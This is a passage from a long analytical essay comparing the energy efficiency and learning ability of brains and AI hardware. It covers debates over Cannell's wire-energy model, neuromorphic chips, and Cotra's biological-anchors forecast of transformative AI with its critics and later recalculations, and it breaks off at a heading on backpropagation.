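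Commenters found counterexamples to Cannell's model of the minimum energy needed to send a bit along a wire. An Ethernet cable can carry 10 billion bits a second in each direction over 100 metres, with electronics that use 2 to 5 watts at each end. That comes to 2 to 5 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit per nanometre, which is at most a twentieth of Cannell's baseline and still below the lower figure he allowed for less reliable signals. Another commenter calculated that a thick coaxial cable would also use less energy than the model allows. Cannell replied that wires inside a chip have to be thin to fit. That is a good reason to expect high losses in chips, but it is an engineering constraint, and the model was supposed to hold for any ordinary wire.

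The weakness also affects his use of Merkle's figure. Cannell divides the 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per millimetre by a million to get 5 × 10⁻²¹ joules per nanometre. This is less than twice kT ln 2, which he takes as a sign that axons are close to ideal. But the division is only meaningful if a signal must use energy separately for each nanometre it travels.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who organised the contest, had given a talk supporting Cannell's view before it began. In *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* he wrote that he had become "much more skeptical" and that the tile model was probably invalid. He still thought many of Cannell's points about the trade-offs in designing brains and chips were sensible and important. Those points hold without the model. For example, current chips use a lot of energy to fetch weights from distant memory, whatever the reason.

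### Cooling, serial steps and aircraft

Other critics accepted the energy figures for the sake of argument and asked whether they limit what a machine can do. Cannell had calculated that a brain ten times smaller in each dimension, with the same power, would reach about 1,180 kelvins if it could lose heat only by radiating it from its surface. Commenters pointed out that a coolant can carry the heat to a much larger surface elsewhere. By one calculation, water flowing at 100 metres a second through pipes with a total cross-section of 0.01 square metres, and warming from 0 to 100 °C, would remove 400 megawatts of heat. Cannell's essay partly allowed for cooling, describing how people cool their brains by sweating and how GPUs stay thin and flat so that fans and metal fins can remove their heat. Cooling therefore constrains the shape of a computer in practice, but the temperatures he calculated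 do not limit its size.

Another objection was that slow neurons limit brains to short chains of steps, so evolution would never have found a method that needed far fewer operations but a thousand steps in a row. One commenter compared this to computing a sine. A programmer allowed only two clock ticks has to store an enormous table of answers, while one allowed 200 can calculate the result with almost no memory.

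Cannell replied that serial computing scales badly. A processor that does one thing at a time and fetches data from random places in memory performs only a few billion operations a second, however densely it is built, and fetching data over long distances wastes energy. The commenter answered that a machine could combine a large parallel processor with a small, fast serial one. Language models now work in a partly serial way. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers performs a million steps in sequence, which would take a brain nearly three hours at a hundred steps a second. This shows that serial methods are useful, though not that they save energy, and brains have little access to them.

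The best-known objection was an analogy with flight. Aircraft use far more energy than birds, but people pay to fly because aircraft are fast. An AI system might likewise be less efficient than a brain and still be worth more. Cannell's answer was that using more power does not easily make thought faster. A network the size of a brain needs about 1,000 GPUs from 2021 just to hold its weights. Those GPUs could run 1,000 copies at roughly human speed, and a million GPUs would run a million copies at the same speed. His argument depends on the chips' memory and holds best for networks as large as the brain. A smaller network that did the same work would run faster, and nobody knows how small such a network could be.

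### Operations per joule

The simplest way to compare the efficiency of a brain and a chip is to divide operations per second by watts. Rubin performs 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers at about 2,300 watts, or 1.7 × 10¹² per joule. On 4-bit numbers, in the mode that skips some values, it reaches 2.2 × 10¹³. The brain's figure depends on which part of Carlsmith's range is right:

| FLOP/s assumed for the brain | FLOPs per joule at 20 W | Against Rubin, 16-bit | Against Rubin, 4-bit |
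|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 5 × 10¹¹ | chip 3.5 times better | chip 43 times better |
| 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹³ | brain 29 times better | brain 2.3 times better |
| 10¹⁷ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | brain 2,900 times better | brain 230 times better |

For 16-bit arithmetic, the brain and the best chips are equally energy-efficient if the brain performs 3.5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which is well inside the range of estimates. This calculation alone therefore does not establish whether the brain is still more efficient.

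The chip's figures are also theoretical maximums. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) estimates that the best training runs use only about 20 per cent of their chips' capacity. If Rubin did no better and still drew full power, it would perform 3.5 × 10¹¹ 16-bit operations per joule, and the brain would be slightly more efficient even at 10¹³.

One commenter on the contest doubted that such comparisons mean anything. A chip's FLOP/s rating describes usable output, since someone can give it that many pairs of numbers each second and get that many answers. Nobody can use a brain's synaptic events this way. In Carlsmith's example of multiplying two five-digit numbers, the person's brain uses 2,000 joules and Rubin needs less than a trillionth of a joule, a difference of more than 10¹⁵ times. That margin is uninformative, as is the brain's advantage on tasks that brains do well and programs do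 badly. Energy per finished task is a better measure where both can do the work.

### Whether the electricity bill matters

Electricity is usually a small part of what an employer pays to use a machine in place of a person. In the discussion under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, Byrnes argued that power costs would hardly matter even if an AI system used 1,000 times as much as a brain. Taking 10 cents per kilowatt-hour as a typical industrial price:

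| Power used for one worker's output | Multiple of the brain | Electricity per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 kW (one Rubin chip and its share of other equipment) | 125 | $0.25 |
| 20 kW | 1,000 | $2 |
| 72.5 kW | about 3,600 | $7.25, the US federal minimum wage |
| 500 kW | 25,000 | $50 |

A Rubin chip costs its owner $3.57 an hour, of which around 7 per cent is electricity. Energy use would determine whether machines surpass brains only if they needed thousands of times as much energy as a brain, which Cannell does not claim. He estimated that a brain-sized AI system on GPUs would use about 1 kilowatt per copy, and noted that human workers cost 10,000 to 100,000 times as much as the energy they use. He and his critics agreed that people would still use AI if it needed a hundred or a thousand times as much energy as a brain, but not if it needed a billion times as much.

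Energy matters more when the machines are numerous. A billion of them at 1 kilowatt each would draw a terawatt, nearly a third of the electricity the world now generates. At the brain's 10 to 20 watts each, they would draw 1 or 2 per cent as much. Efficiency could therefore limit the number of artificial workers long after it has stopped determining whether a single one is worth running.

Some commenters on the contest thought energy requirements might also affect who can build advanced AI. One suggested that governments could control it more easily if every such system needed at least 10 kilowatts than if it ran on a home computer. Another replied that a single data-centre rack uses 10 kilowatts, so the requirement would hardly hinder a company.

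### What neuromorphic chips have achieved

If Cannell is right, the most efficient hardware should come from engineers who copy the brain's layout. Neuromorphic chips put memory and processing together and send signals only when an artificial neuron fires. IBM's TrueNorth, introduced in 2014, identified people and vehicles in video on less than a tenth of a watt. Hala Point, which Intel delivered to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024, connects 1,152 of the company's Loihi 2 chips in a box the size of a microwave oven. In 2025 Zhejiang University announced Darwin Monkey, a 960-chip system that its developers have used to simulate animal brains and run a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

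| System | Neurons | Synapses | Power | Watts per synapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth | 1 million | 256 million | about 0.07 W | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Hala Point | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | up to 2,600 W | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Darwin Monkey | over 2 billion | over 100 billion | about 2,000 W | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Human brain | about 86 billion | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | about 20 W | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ to 2 × 10⁻¹³ |

Per synapse, Hala Point uses 100,000 to a million times as much power as a brain. Intel says it can run all its neurons 20 times faster than biological ones, but even after adjusting for speed, it uses at least 5,000 times as much power per synapse. A biological synapse also probably does more than an artificial one. On ordinary AI models, Intel reports up to 1.5 × 10¹³ 8-bit operations per joule for Hala Point. Rubin's efficiency is in the same range, so the brain-like layout gives no clear advantage on the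 work most customers want done.

Chips that keep memory beside computation have done better without artificial spikes. In 2024 IBM ran a language model with 3 billion weights on 16 of its NorthPole cards, which store every weight on the same chip as the circuits that use it. The cards produced 28,356 tokens a second on 672 watts. IBM reported that they were about 73 times as energy-efficient as the GPU with the closest response time. But each NorthPole chip holds only 224 megabytes, so Kimi K3's 1,094 gigabytes of weights would fill nearly 5,000 of them. Biological synapses are both small and close to where the brain uses them, and no chip yet combines these advantages at a comparable scale.

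Analog chips come closer to Cannell's idea of a synapse. Many store each weight in a memristor, a component that keeps whatever electrical resistance it is set to, so that the current through it performs the multiplication. Cannell cited designs that use about 10⁻¹⁴ joules for a low-precision operation, a few times less than Rubin's best figure. Some used as little as 10⁻¹⁵ joules, his estimate for a synapse, but only at less than 4 bits of precision. These figures are for individual operations, and a complete computer also uses energy to convert and move the results.

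### Dettmers on the end of GPU progress

Dettmers, who in 2015 had estimated the brain's computing power at 10²¹ FLOP/s, reached a conclusion close to Cannell's by looking at chips alone. He argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that discussions of superintelligence neglect the physical side of computing. A processor has to bring data together before it can combine them. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but they help much less with moving data, which Dettmers says takes resources that grow with the square of the distance. Memory therefore takes up a growing share of each chip, and extra arithmetic circuits would mostly sit idle.

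He believes that GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018. Since then, he writes, manufacturers have relied on one-time improvements, such as specialised matrix circuits, faster memory and the step from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit and then 4-bit ones. Below 4 bits, lost accuracy or extra memory use would cancel the gain in speed. He expected gains from better arrangements of whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027, and thought that adding computing power would keep improving AI for only one or two more years. Each equal step in performance requires multiplying the resources used, and falling hardware costs would no longer offset the increase. He thinks a superintelligence would face the same limit, because it would have no better chips left to design.

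Dan Fu of the computing company Together AI replied a week later. According to Together AI's summary, he started from the 20 per cent utilisation figure and added that chips often use less than a tenth of their capacity when they run finished models. Better software could recover some of the rest. Fu also pointed out that the models of late 2025 had been trained on older hardware, and that clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest chips had yet to show their effect. Neither point refutes Dettmers's claim about the chips themselves. Raising utilisation from 20 to 100 per cent, which nobody expects, would give a fivefold gain, and this too could happen only once. A reader of the essay objected that it ignored analog hardware such as memristors, which might be far more efficient than GPUs.

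The claim that price-performance peaked in 2018 conflicts with Epoch AI's measurements. They show it improving by 49 per cent a year after adjusting for the number of bits, so the switch to shorter numbers cannot explain the gain. Rubin's gain of up to 5.4 times in text per megawatt also came after the essay. Some of that gain may come from the rack-level changes that Dettmers expected to continue briefly, and one generation is not enough to show that they will last.

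Cannell's forecast for GPUs can be tested more precisely. He expected their energy efficiency to improve less than tenfold from that of a 2021 GPU, which by his figures performed about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s at 300 watts, or 3.3 × 10¹¹ operations per joule. The Rubin GPU is already about five times as efficient as that on 16-bit numbers. If Cannell is right, ordinary chips can improve by no more than another factor of two, and two or three more generations should be enough to confirm or refute this.

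## Cotra's forecast from the cost of training

Moravec, Carlsmith and Cannell asked what it takes to run a machine that does as much as a brain. Such a machine also needs a program. Developers produce present-day AI models by training them, which takes far more computing than running the finished model. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much more, and when a developer could afford it. Her model gave a 10 per cent chance of this happening by 2031, 50 per cent by about 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

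"TAI" stands for transformative AI. According to Epoch AI's summary of the report, Cotra meant a single trained model that, with many copies running, would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. This is a loose kind of performance parity, since the model need not match people on any particular list of tasks. Cotra released the report as a draft, and in *Draft report on AI timelines* she described the numbers as "very much in flux". Most later writers on the subject still either built on her forecast or attacked it.

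### What a brain cost to train

Cotra's central guess was that a transformative model would run at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, or about 3 × 10²³ operations a year. Her middle hypothesis was that training it would take 3 × 10³⁴ operations, as many as the model would perform in 100 billion years. Moravec's thousandfold allowance for learning is far smaller than this.

The brain shows that some amount of training is enough to produce general intelligence, but the amount depends on when we consider that training to have begun. It took about 10²⁴ operations if we count from birth and about 10⁴¹ if we count from the first animals that had neurons. Cotra called quantities like these biological anchors and built six hypotheses around them.

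The lifetime anchor is the simplest:

- 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the middle of Carlsmith's range for the brain
- × 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, roughly the age at which she supposed people become most productive
- = 10²⁴ FLOP

AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft, had already used a tenth of that in 2019. Cotra doubted that developers could match the efficiency of a child, so she multiplied the figure by 1,000. GPT-3 had trained on about a hundred human lifetimes of reading and AlphaStar on 10,000 lifetimes of play, and neither was close to transforming the economy. Babies also seem to be born with some knowledge from evolution, such as what a face looks like. Christiano, who also advised on this project, had briefly compared human inventions with their natural counterparts and found that they tended to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make.

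Even 10²⁷ seemed too low to Cotra, because if so little computing could produce a model worth trillions of dollars, some company would probably have bought that computing already. She therefore ruled out any requirement below AlphaStar's 10²³ and lowered the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. The adjustment removed about 30 per cent of the lifetime anchor's probability and raised its median to 10²⁸.

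For the evolution anchor, she added up the computing of all the nervous systems that led to ours:

- about 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons
- × 10²¹ animals alive at any moment
- × 10⁴ FLOP/s for each animal
- = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The typical animal in this sum is a nematode, a tiny worm. By Cotra's estimate, nematodes are so numerous that together they perform about 10²⁵ operations a second, slightly more than seven billion human brains. She thought engineers could improve on natural selection fairly easily, for example by using smaller populations and clearer measures of success. She did not lower the total to reflect this, partly to make up for omissions such as the evolution that preceded neurons.

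### Anchors based on the size of the model

Neither of those sums depends on how AI developers actually train models. For her other hypotheses Cotra used a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × N

F is the number of operations the model performs per "subjective second", the time it needs to process what a person processes in one second, which is three or four words when reading. H is the effective horizon, the number of subjective seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. N is the number of these stretches of experience that training requires. It grows with the number of weights in the model, at a rate Cotra estimated from existing systems.

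Cotra set F at 10¹⁶, ten times her figure for the brain, because she expected the designs of 2020 to be less efficient than biology. Existing networks performed between 1 and 100 operations per weight for each input, and a model working at human speed might process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second. At those rates, a model with this value of F would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ weights. Her central figure was 3 × 10¹⁴, close to the number of synapses in a brain.

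The horizon was her greatest uncertainty. A model that predicts the next word finds out almost at once whether it was right. A model that handles customer service calls might have to wait a few minutes. Evolution could judge a change to a brain only by whether its owner survived and had children, which took decades. If a transformative model needs abilities that only such slow feedback can teach, each training example becomes millions of times more expensive. Cotra considered everything from one second to several years plausible and divided the range into short horizons (up to 17 minutes), medium (up to 12 days) and long (up to 32 years). The middle of the medium range gives:

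- 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second
- × 32,000 subjective seconds, or about 9 hours
- × about 10¹⁴ examples, the number that her median implies
- = about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP

The genome anchor keeps a long horizon, about five years, but gives the model only 750 million weights, one for each byte of information in the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched among short genomes that can build large brains, a much smaller search than one among all possible brains. Cotra was sceptical because a mouse's genome is about as long as a person's. If the hypothesis were right, $2.25 million would have paid to train a model a tenth the size of a mouse brain that could pick up new video games as a person does. In 2020 nobody had such a model, although several groups had tried to build one.

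The table gives her medians, with the weights that Epoch AI lists in its summary:

| Hypothesis | Basis | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | one brain for 32 years, × 1,000, then adjusted | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | about 32 seconds per example | 10³¹ | 15% |
| Genome | 750 million weights, about 5 years per example | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | about 9 hours per example | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
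| Neural network, long horizon | about 1 year per example | 10³⁸ | 20% |
| Evolution | all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | | above the evolution anchor | 10% |

A real job mixes skills that people learn over different lengths of time, and Cotra showed that the cost of training depends heavily on the mixture. Suppose developers spend a fixed share of the training data on the quickest skills, the same share of what remains on the next quickest, and so on. Lowering that share from 80 to 20 per cent raises the average horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years and makes training cost about 150,000 times as much. Nothing known in 2020 favoured one share over the other, and Cotra wrote that people's intuitions about this question explained much of their disagreement about dates.

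### From a requirement to a date

All these figures assume the methods of 2020. To estimate when a developer could afford that much computation, Cotra projected three trends. She expected developers to increase their spending rapidly until 2025 and then double it every two years, up to 1 per cent of the GDP of the world's largest economy. She assumed that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. She also assumed that the amount of computation required would halve every two to three years as algorithms improved, until it had fallen by two to five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor.

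For each year, the model then gives the probability that the richest project can buy enough computation to meet the requirement. The limits flatten the curve late in the century. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* points out that in the model algorithms stop improving after about 45 years and prices stop falling after about 50, so only economic growth then increases the amount a project can buy. Using the evolution anchor alone, the probability reaches 50 per cent only around 2090 and stays there.

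The result is sensitive to the inputs. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists Cotra's probabilities for 2036 as 18 per cent on her best guesses, 2 per cent on conservative ones and 45 per cent on aggressive ones. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, she wrote that her own estimate in 2020 had been about 15 per cent by 2036, with a median of about 2050.

A simplified version shows where the sensitivity comes from. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020. Suppose that a transformative model would take 10³⁵ with the same methods, near the medium-horizon anchor. The gap is twelve orders of magnitude. More spending, cheaper chips and better algorithms all help to close it, and multiplying the three gives the growth of "effective compute", the operations performed adjusted for how well the algorithms use them. Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 work out as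 follows:

- spending: 1.41-fold a year
- × chip prices: 1.32-fold
- × algorithms: 1.26- to 1.41-fold
- = about 2.5-fold a year

If effective compute grows g-fold a year, the gap closes in 12 ÷ log₁₀ g years. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), a review of the forecast, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that forecasters had expected g to be 3.6 and that Epoch AI has since measured it at 10.7.

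| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to close the gap | Date, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |

Making the training requirement a thousand times larger or smaller moves the date by about five years if computation grows 3.6-fold a year, and by about three years if it grows 10.7-fold. Switching from one growth rate to the other moves the date by ten years.

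### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, wrote his 2021 essay as a series of imaginary conversations with forecasters, beginning with Moravec and ending with Open Philanthropy. His main objection is that "the resource gets consumed differently". A brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. That mistake is obvious because people know how differently brains and chips use electricity. Yudkowsky argues that people know much less about how brains and future AI systems use computation, so they have no reason to expect the amounts to be similar.

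In his account, the date depends on how much computing is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing a mind requires given that knowledge. Only the availability of computing can be extrapolated from a graph. The requirement falls as knowledge grows, but nobody knows from what level or how fast. He thought that including the computing needed for training didn't help. He recalled that in about 2006 somebody had already added up the computing done by evolution and reached roughly 10⁴³ operations, a figure he considered as uninformative as Moravec's 10¹³ operations a second.

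Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec offers the reasonable defence that evolution has no foresight, so if it could produce intelligence with a certain amount of computing, engineers with the same amount should manage it before long. Yudkowsky answers that, by the same reasoning, existing supercomputers should match the agility and vision of spiders better than they do.

The 20-watt comparison is strongest as an objection to the lifetime and evolution anchors, which assume that engineers will use computation about as efficiently as a child or natural selection did, give or take a few orders of magnitude. Those two anchors together have only 15 per cent of the weight. The neural-network anchors, with 65 per cent, base the model's speed on the brain but estimate training compute from how existing networks scale. They depend instead on the assumption that the methods of 2020 would still work with more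 than a hundred billion times as much training compute.

Yudkowsky thought that assumption was probably false too. He suspected that GPT-3's exact design, scaled up to the size of a brain and trained with the techniques of the day, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4. He also noticed that the report's median date was thirty years away, as AI forecasts always are according to a half-joking law he credits to the writer Charles Platt.

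### A bound or a best guess

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to lead Open Philanthropy, replied that much of this was aimed at claims the report does not make. He had argued in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, on his blog Cold Takes, that the method is useful even though most of the specific criticisms he had heard were right. He reasoned that the anchors describe one very expensive way to build transformative AI, and that anyone who can afford it can use it or any cheaper method found in the meantime. The forecast date is therefore a soft upper limit, and a new paradigm would only make AI arrive sooner. Cotra had written much the same in the report.

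This is a good answer to the 20-watt comparison, because an upper limit requires only one method that works, whether or not it resembles the brain's method or the one that developers eventually use. But Yudkowsky thought the method probably would not work, while Karnofsky thought that something close to the GPT design probably would, given enough computing and a few more decades of new ideas.

Karnofsky also granted that the report gives people who expect AI soon for other reasons no reason to change their minds. It is less clear how he used the limit himself, because his own median was about 2060, some years later than the report's, and an upper limit should normally be later than one's best guess. He explained that he moves such results towards later dates because a claim this large carries a burden of proof. Cotra adjusted in both directions, because she expected the model to overestimate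 the chance of AI in the first few years, when data or regulation might hold developers back, and to underestimate it late in the century, when researchers would probably have found other routes. She ended up treating the output as a central estimate, as most readers did.

Karnofsky replied that the forecast fit Platt's law only loosely, and that he knew several people who had drawn medians of 15 years or less from the same analysis. Those shorter medians make it less likely that the method leads everyone to the same comfortable date. They also show that the method does little to settle the date unless people agree on the inputs.

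### A complicated model that depends on a few inputs

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist had made that complaint more directly. According to Astral Codex Ten, he thought the whole model essentially restated the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, developers can eventually afford any amount of it, even enough to simulate 500 million years of evolution. How carefully the anchors were estimated then makes little difference to whether AI arrives.

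nostalgebraist added in passing that the forecast of algorithmic progress relied on a single paper about image classifiers. Cotra had written that she spent less time on that forecast than on any other main component. He praised her openness but objected that she had "spent time on the wrong things". *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* (2022) describes the same imbalance, with most of her work going into the computing requirement, which spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, and relatively little into prices, algorithms and spending.

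One reader of the draft defended the approach by comparing it to a climate model. Anyone who thinks data will be scarcer than computing can enter that assumption and see how the forecast changes, so disagreements about AI become disagreements about particular numbers. This is better than arguing about dates directly, but it doesn't make the published dates more reliable. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research pointed out that they were overconfident. Cotra had entered single values for the rates at which prices fell and algorithms improved, rather than ranges that would have reflected how little anyone knew about them.

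### Davidson's model and its recalculation

Tom Davidson, another researcher at Open Philanthropy, extended the method in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). He mainly added the idea that AI systems would start to speed up research on chips and software before they could do everything people do. His best guess was that a model able to perform all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as one that could readily perform 20 per cent of them, measured by economic value. The partly capable models would help developers build the fully capable one. Like Cotra, Davidson assumed that AI would come from improving existing methods, and in his summary for Open Philanthropy he counted all software improvements as increases in effective compute.

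Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports the resulting forecast that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of jobs to all of them, and will be clearly superhuman within another year. In Alexander's account, the feedback from AI research also brought the median date forward from 2053 to 2043.

In 2025 John Crox checked Davidson's inputs against Epoch AI's data and made two changes. He used the measured growth in effective compute, which was more than four times the original model's rate of about 2.5-fold a year. This moved full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. He also lowered the compute required for full automation from 10³⁶ effective FLOP to about 2 × 10³², by applying Davidson's reasoning to his own guess that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks. This change alone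 moved the date to 2032. With both changes, the central scenario gave 2028, and the average over all his scenarios was about 2030.

The 2.5 per cent figure, which is a guess, moved the date slightly further than the measured faster growth did. Crox wrote that the figure was hard to support with data and considered anything from 1 to 10 per cent plausible.

### How fast algorithms improve

In his 2026 review, Alexander attributes the late date mostly to an underestimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson assumed that algorithms would become 30 per cent more efficient each year, while Epoch AI's figure is 200 per cent, a tripling. Alexander judges that they came close on spending and the price of chips, and missed only that developers were also training for longer.

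Cotra's main evidence came from a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much computing successive image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012. By 2019 the best one needed 44 times less. She also cited progress in mixed integer programming, a standard method for scheduling and planning problems, and Grace's earlier study of six fields:

| Measurement | Time for the requirement to halve | Yearly improvement |
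|---|---|---|
| Matching AlexNet, 2012 to 2019 | 16 months | 1.7-fold |
| Mixed integer programming, 1996 to 2017 | 13 months | 1.9-fold |
| Grace's six fields, as Christiano read them | 13 to 36 months | 1.3- to 1.9-fold |
| Cotra's assumption | 24 to 36 months | 1.3- to 1.4-fold |
| Frontier AI models, by Epoch AI's estimate | about 8 months | 3-fold |

Cotra deliberately chose a slower rate than her main source reported, because researchers could tune their methods directly to AlexNet's benchmark but not to a transformative model that did not exist yet. The argument was sensible, but it moved her estimate in the wrong direction. In orders of magnitude, this adjustment explains just under a third of the difference between her rate and Epoch AI's, and the rest came from the evidence itself. Alexander's explanation is that the measured rate varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the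 task, and that matching AlexNet was an easy task for which researchers had already found the obvious improvements.

Alexander probably attributes too much of the forecast's error to algorithmic progress. His figure for expected growth, 3.6-fold a year, equals Epoch AI's estimate for physical computing alone, while both Cotra's later assumptions and Crox's account of Davidson's model imply only about 2.5-fold. At that lower rate, the simplified gap of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 30 years to close. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress reduces that to 16 years, and correcting only the growth in physical computing reduces it to 18. Alexander's view fits the period up to 2025, when Cotra did expect spending to surge, better than the period afterwards, when she expected spending to slow to a doubling every two years.

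*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's figures with those from a 2022 forecasting tournament. The tournament's superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier contests, were further off than Cotra about how much computing a dollar would buy, and their 90 per cent range excluded the estimate current at the time of the comparison. When asked directly about transformative AI, they gave later dates than Cotra's model produced from their own inputs.

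### Scoring the forecast before its date

Transformative AI has not arrived, so only the inputs to Cotra's forecast can be checked against data so far. When Alexander calls her median of 2052 about twenty years too late, he is comparing it with what forecasters expect now.

They can at least show how far training has come. If algorithms had improved threefold a year since 2020, the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP behind Grok 4, released in July 2025, were worth 243 times as much in the terms of Cotra's report, or about 1.2 × 10²⁹. Applying Epoch AI's 10.7-fold growth from that point gives a date for each anchor:

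| Anchor | Median requirement (2020 methods) | Still to go in July 2025 | Date at 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | none | already passed |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 80-fold | 2027 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 25,000-fold | 2029 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 250,000-fold | 2030 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 800 million-fold | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 800 billion-fold | 2037 |

The last two dates are too early, because spending cannot keep growing at its recent pace for another decade. The others are close to what many forecasters now expect. Alexander notes that keeping only an anchor with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the forecast, since the very high and very low anchors cancel out.

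Cotra's central prediction was that AI would improve mainly because developers would train known methods with much more computing power, and that is largely what happened. Yudkowsky expected a change of paradigm, but Alexander finds none so far. He considers the nearest candidate, the introduction in 2024 of models that reason at length before they answer, too small a change to qualify. Models have also become much more capable than GPT-4. This does not quite refute Yudkowsky's suspicion about GPT-3's design, because developers added new kinds of training rather than simply enlarging the old system.

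Yudkowsky was more successful on dates. He argued that AI would come sooner than 2050 because either existing methods would succeed early or researchers would find better ones. If current forecasts are right, he was right about the timing, but for the reason he thought less likely. His objection to the anchors is unresolved. Better data on growth cannot show that 10³⁵ FLOP is the right requirement, and Crox's recalculation depended at least as much on a new guess about the requirement as on the data.

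Karnofsky's reading of the forecast as an upper limit is the hardest to fault, because AI in 2030 would be consistent with a limit in the 2050s. But in that case, a government that had prepared for the limit would be twenty years late. Nostalgebraist was right that a few neglected inputs determined the result, though he mostly emphasized Moore's law, which has mattered less than algorithms and spending.

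Larger training runs will soon test the anchors more directly. Training compute has already passed the median of the lifetime anchor without an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which counts against that anchor, though Cotra never favoured it. If compute passes the short-horizon median in 2027 and the medium-horizon median a few years later, still without such an effect, nearly half the probability she gave to the neural-network anchors will have gone to requirements that were too low, and the long horizons she feared will look much more likely.

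## Hinton's argument that digital systems can learn more than brains

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks machines may already learn better than people in some ways. Many copies of one model can learn from different data and pool the results. Machines can also use backpropagation, the standard method of training AI models, which he suspects is better than whatever method the brain uses. Cotra, by contrast, assumed that machines would learn less efficiently than people, and multiplied the computing done in a human lifetime by 1,000 to allow for it. If Hinton is right, machines could overtake people even if brains use energy very efficiently, as Cannell argues.

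### Mortal and immortal computation

Hinton points out in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that digital chips need a lot of energy and very precise manufacturing, but any two of them will run the same program in exactly the same way. The owner of a trained model can therefore store its weights, scrap the computer and get the same model back by loading the weights into a new one, which is why Hinton calls such a model immortal.

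An analogue machine, which represents numbers by quantities such as currents, can use far less power than a digital one, but no two analogue machines behave quite alike. A suitable learning procedure could adjust each machine until it worked well, and could even exploit its peculiarities without anyone measuring them. Hinton calls this mortal computation, because the resulting weights would suit only that machine and the knowledge would be lost when the hardware failed.

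Brains are mortal in this sense. In *Geoffrey Hinton*, an interview on the company Sana's podcast, Hinton explains that the connection strengths in one person's brain would be no use in another's because the neurons differ. People have to pass on knowledge through language instead. When someone speaks, the listener's brain changes its connections so that the listener might have produced the same sentences. Hinton compares this with distillation, in which one AI model learns to imitate the outputs of another.

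### How copies share what they learn

Copies of a digital model can skip the sentences. They start with the same weights, and each copy reads different data and calculates how it would change every weight. The copies then exchange these changes and all apply the average:

new weight = old weight + (change 1 + change 2 + … + change n) ÷ n

Suppose a weight is 0.50 and three copies of a model calculate changes of +0.04, −0.01 and +0.03. The average is +0.02, so all three set the weight to 0.52. After doing this for every weight, the copies are identical again and each has learned something from all the data. Developers already train large models in much this way, using thousands of chips.

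Hinton compares the two ways of sharing by the amount of information exchanged. TeamDay's *Geoffrey Hinton*, a summary of one of his talks, gives his estimate that a sentence carries about 100 bits. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits. Those figures imply:

- 10¹² bits ÷ 100 bits per sentence = 10 billion sentences
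- at one sentence every five seconds, 5 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 1,600 years of continuous speech
- over a cable carrying 10 billion bits a second, 100 seconds

The cable transfers information 500 million times as fast as the speaker. Hinton himself makes a more modest claim in the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, where he says digital copies are "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information". He sees this as one reason chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person.

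### How backpropagation works

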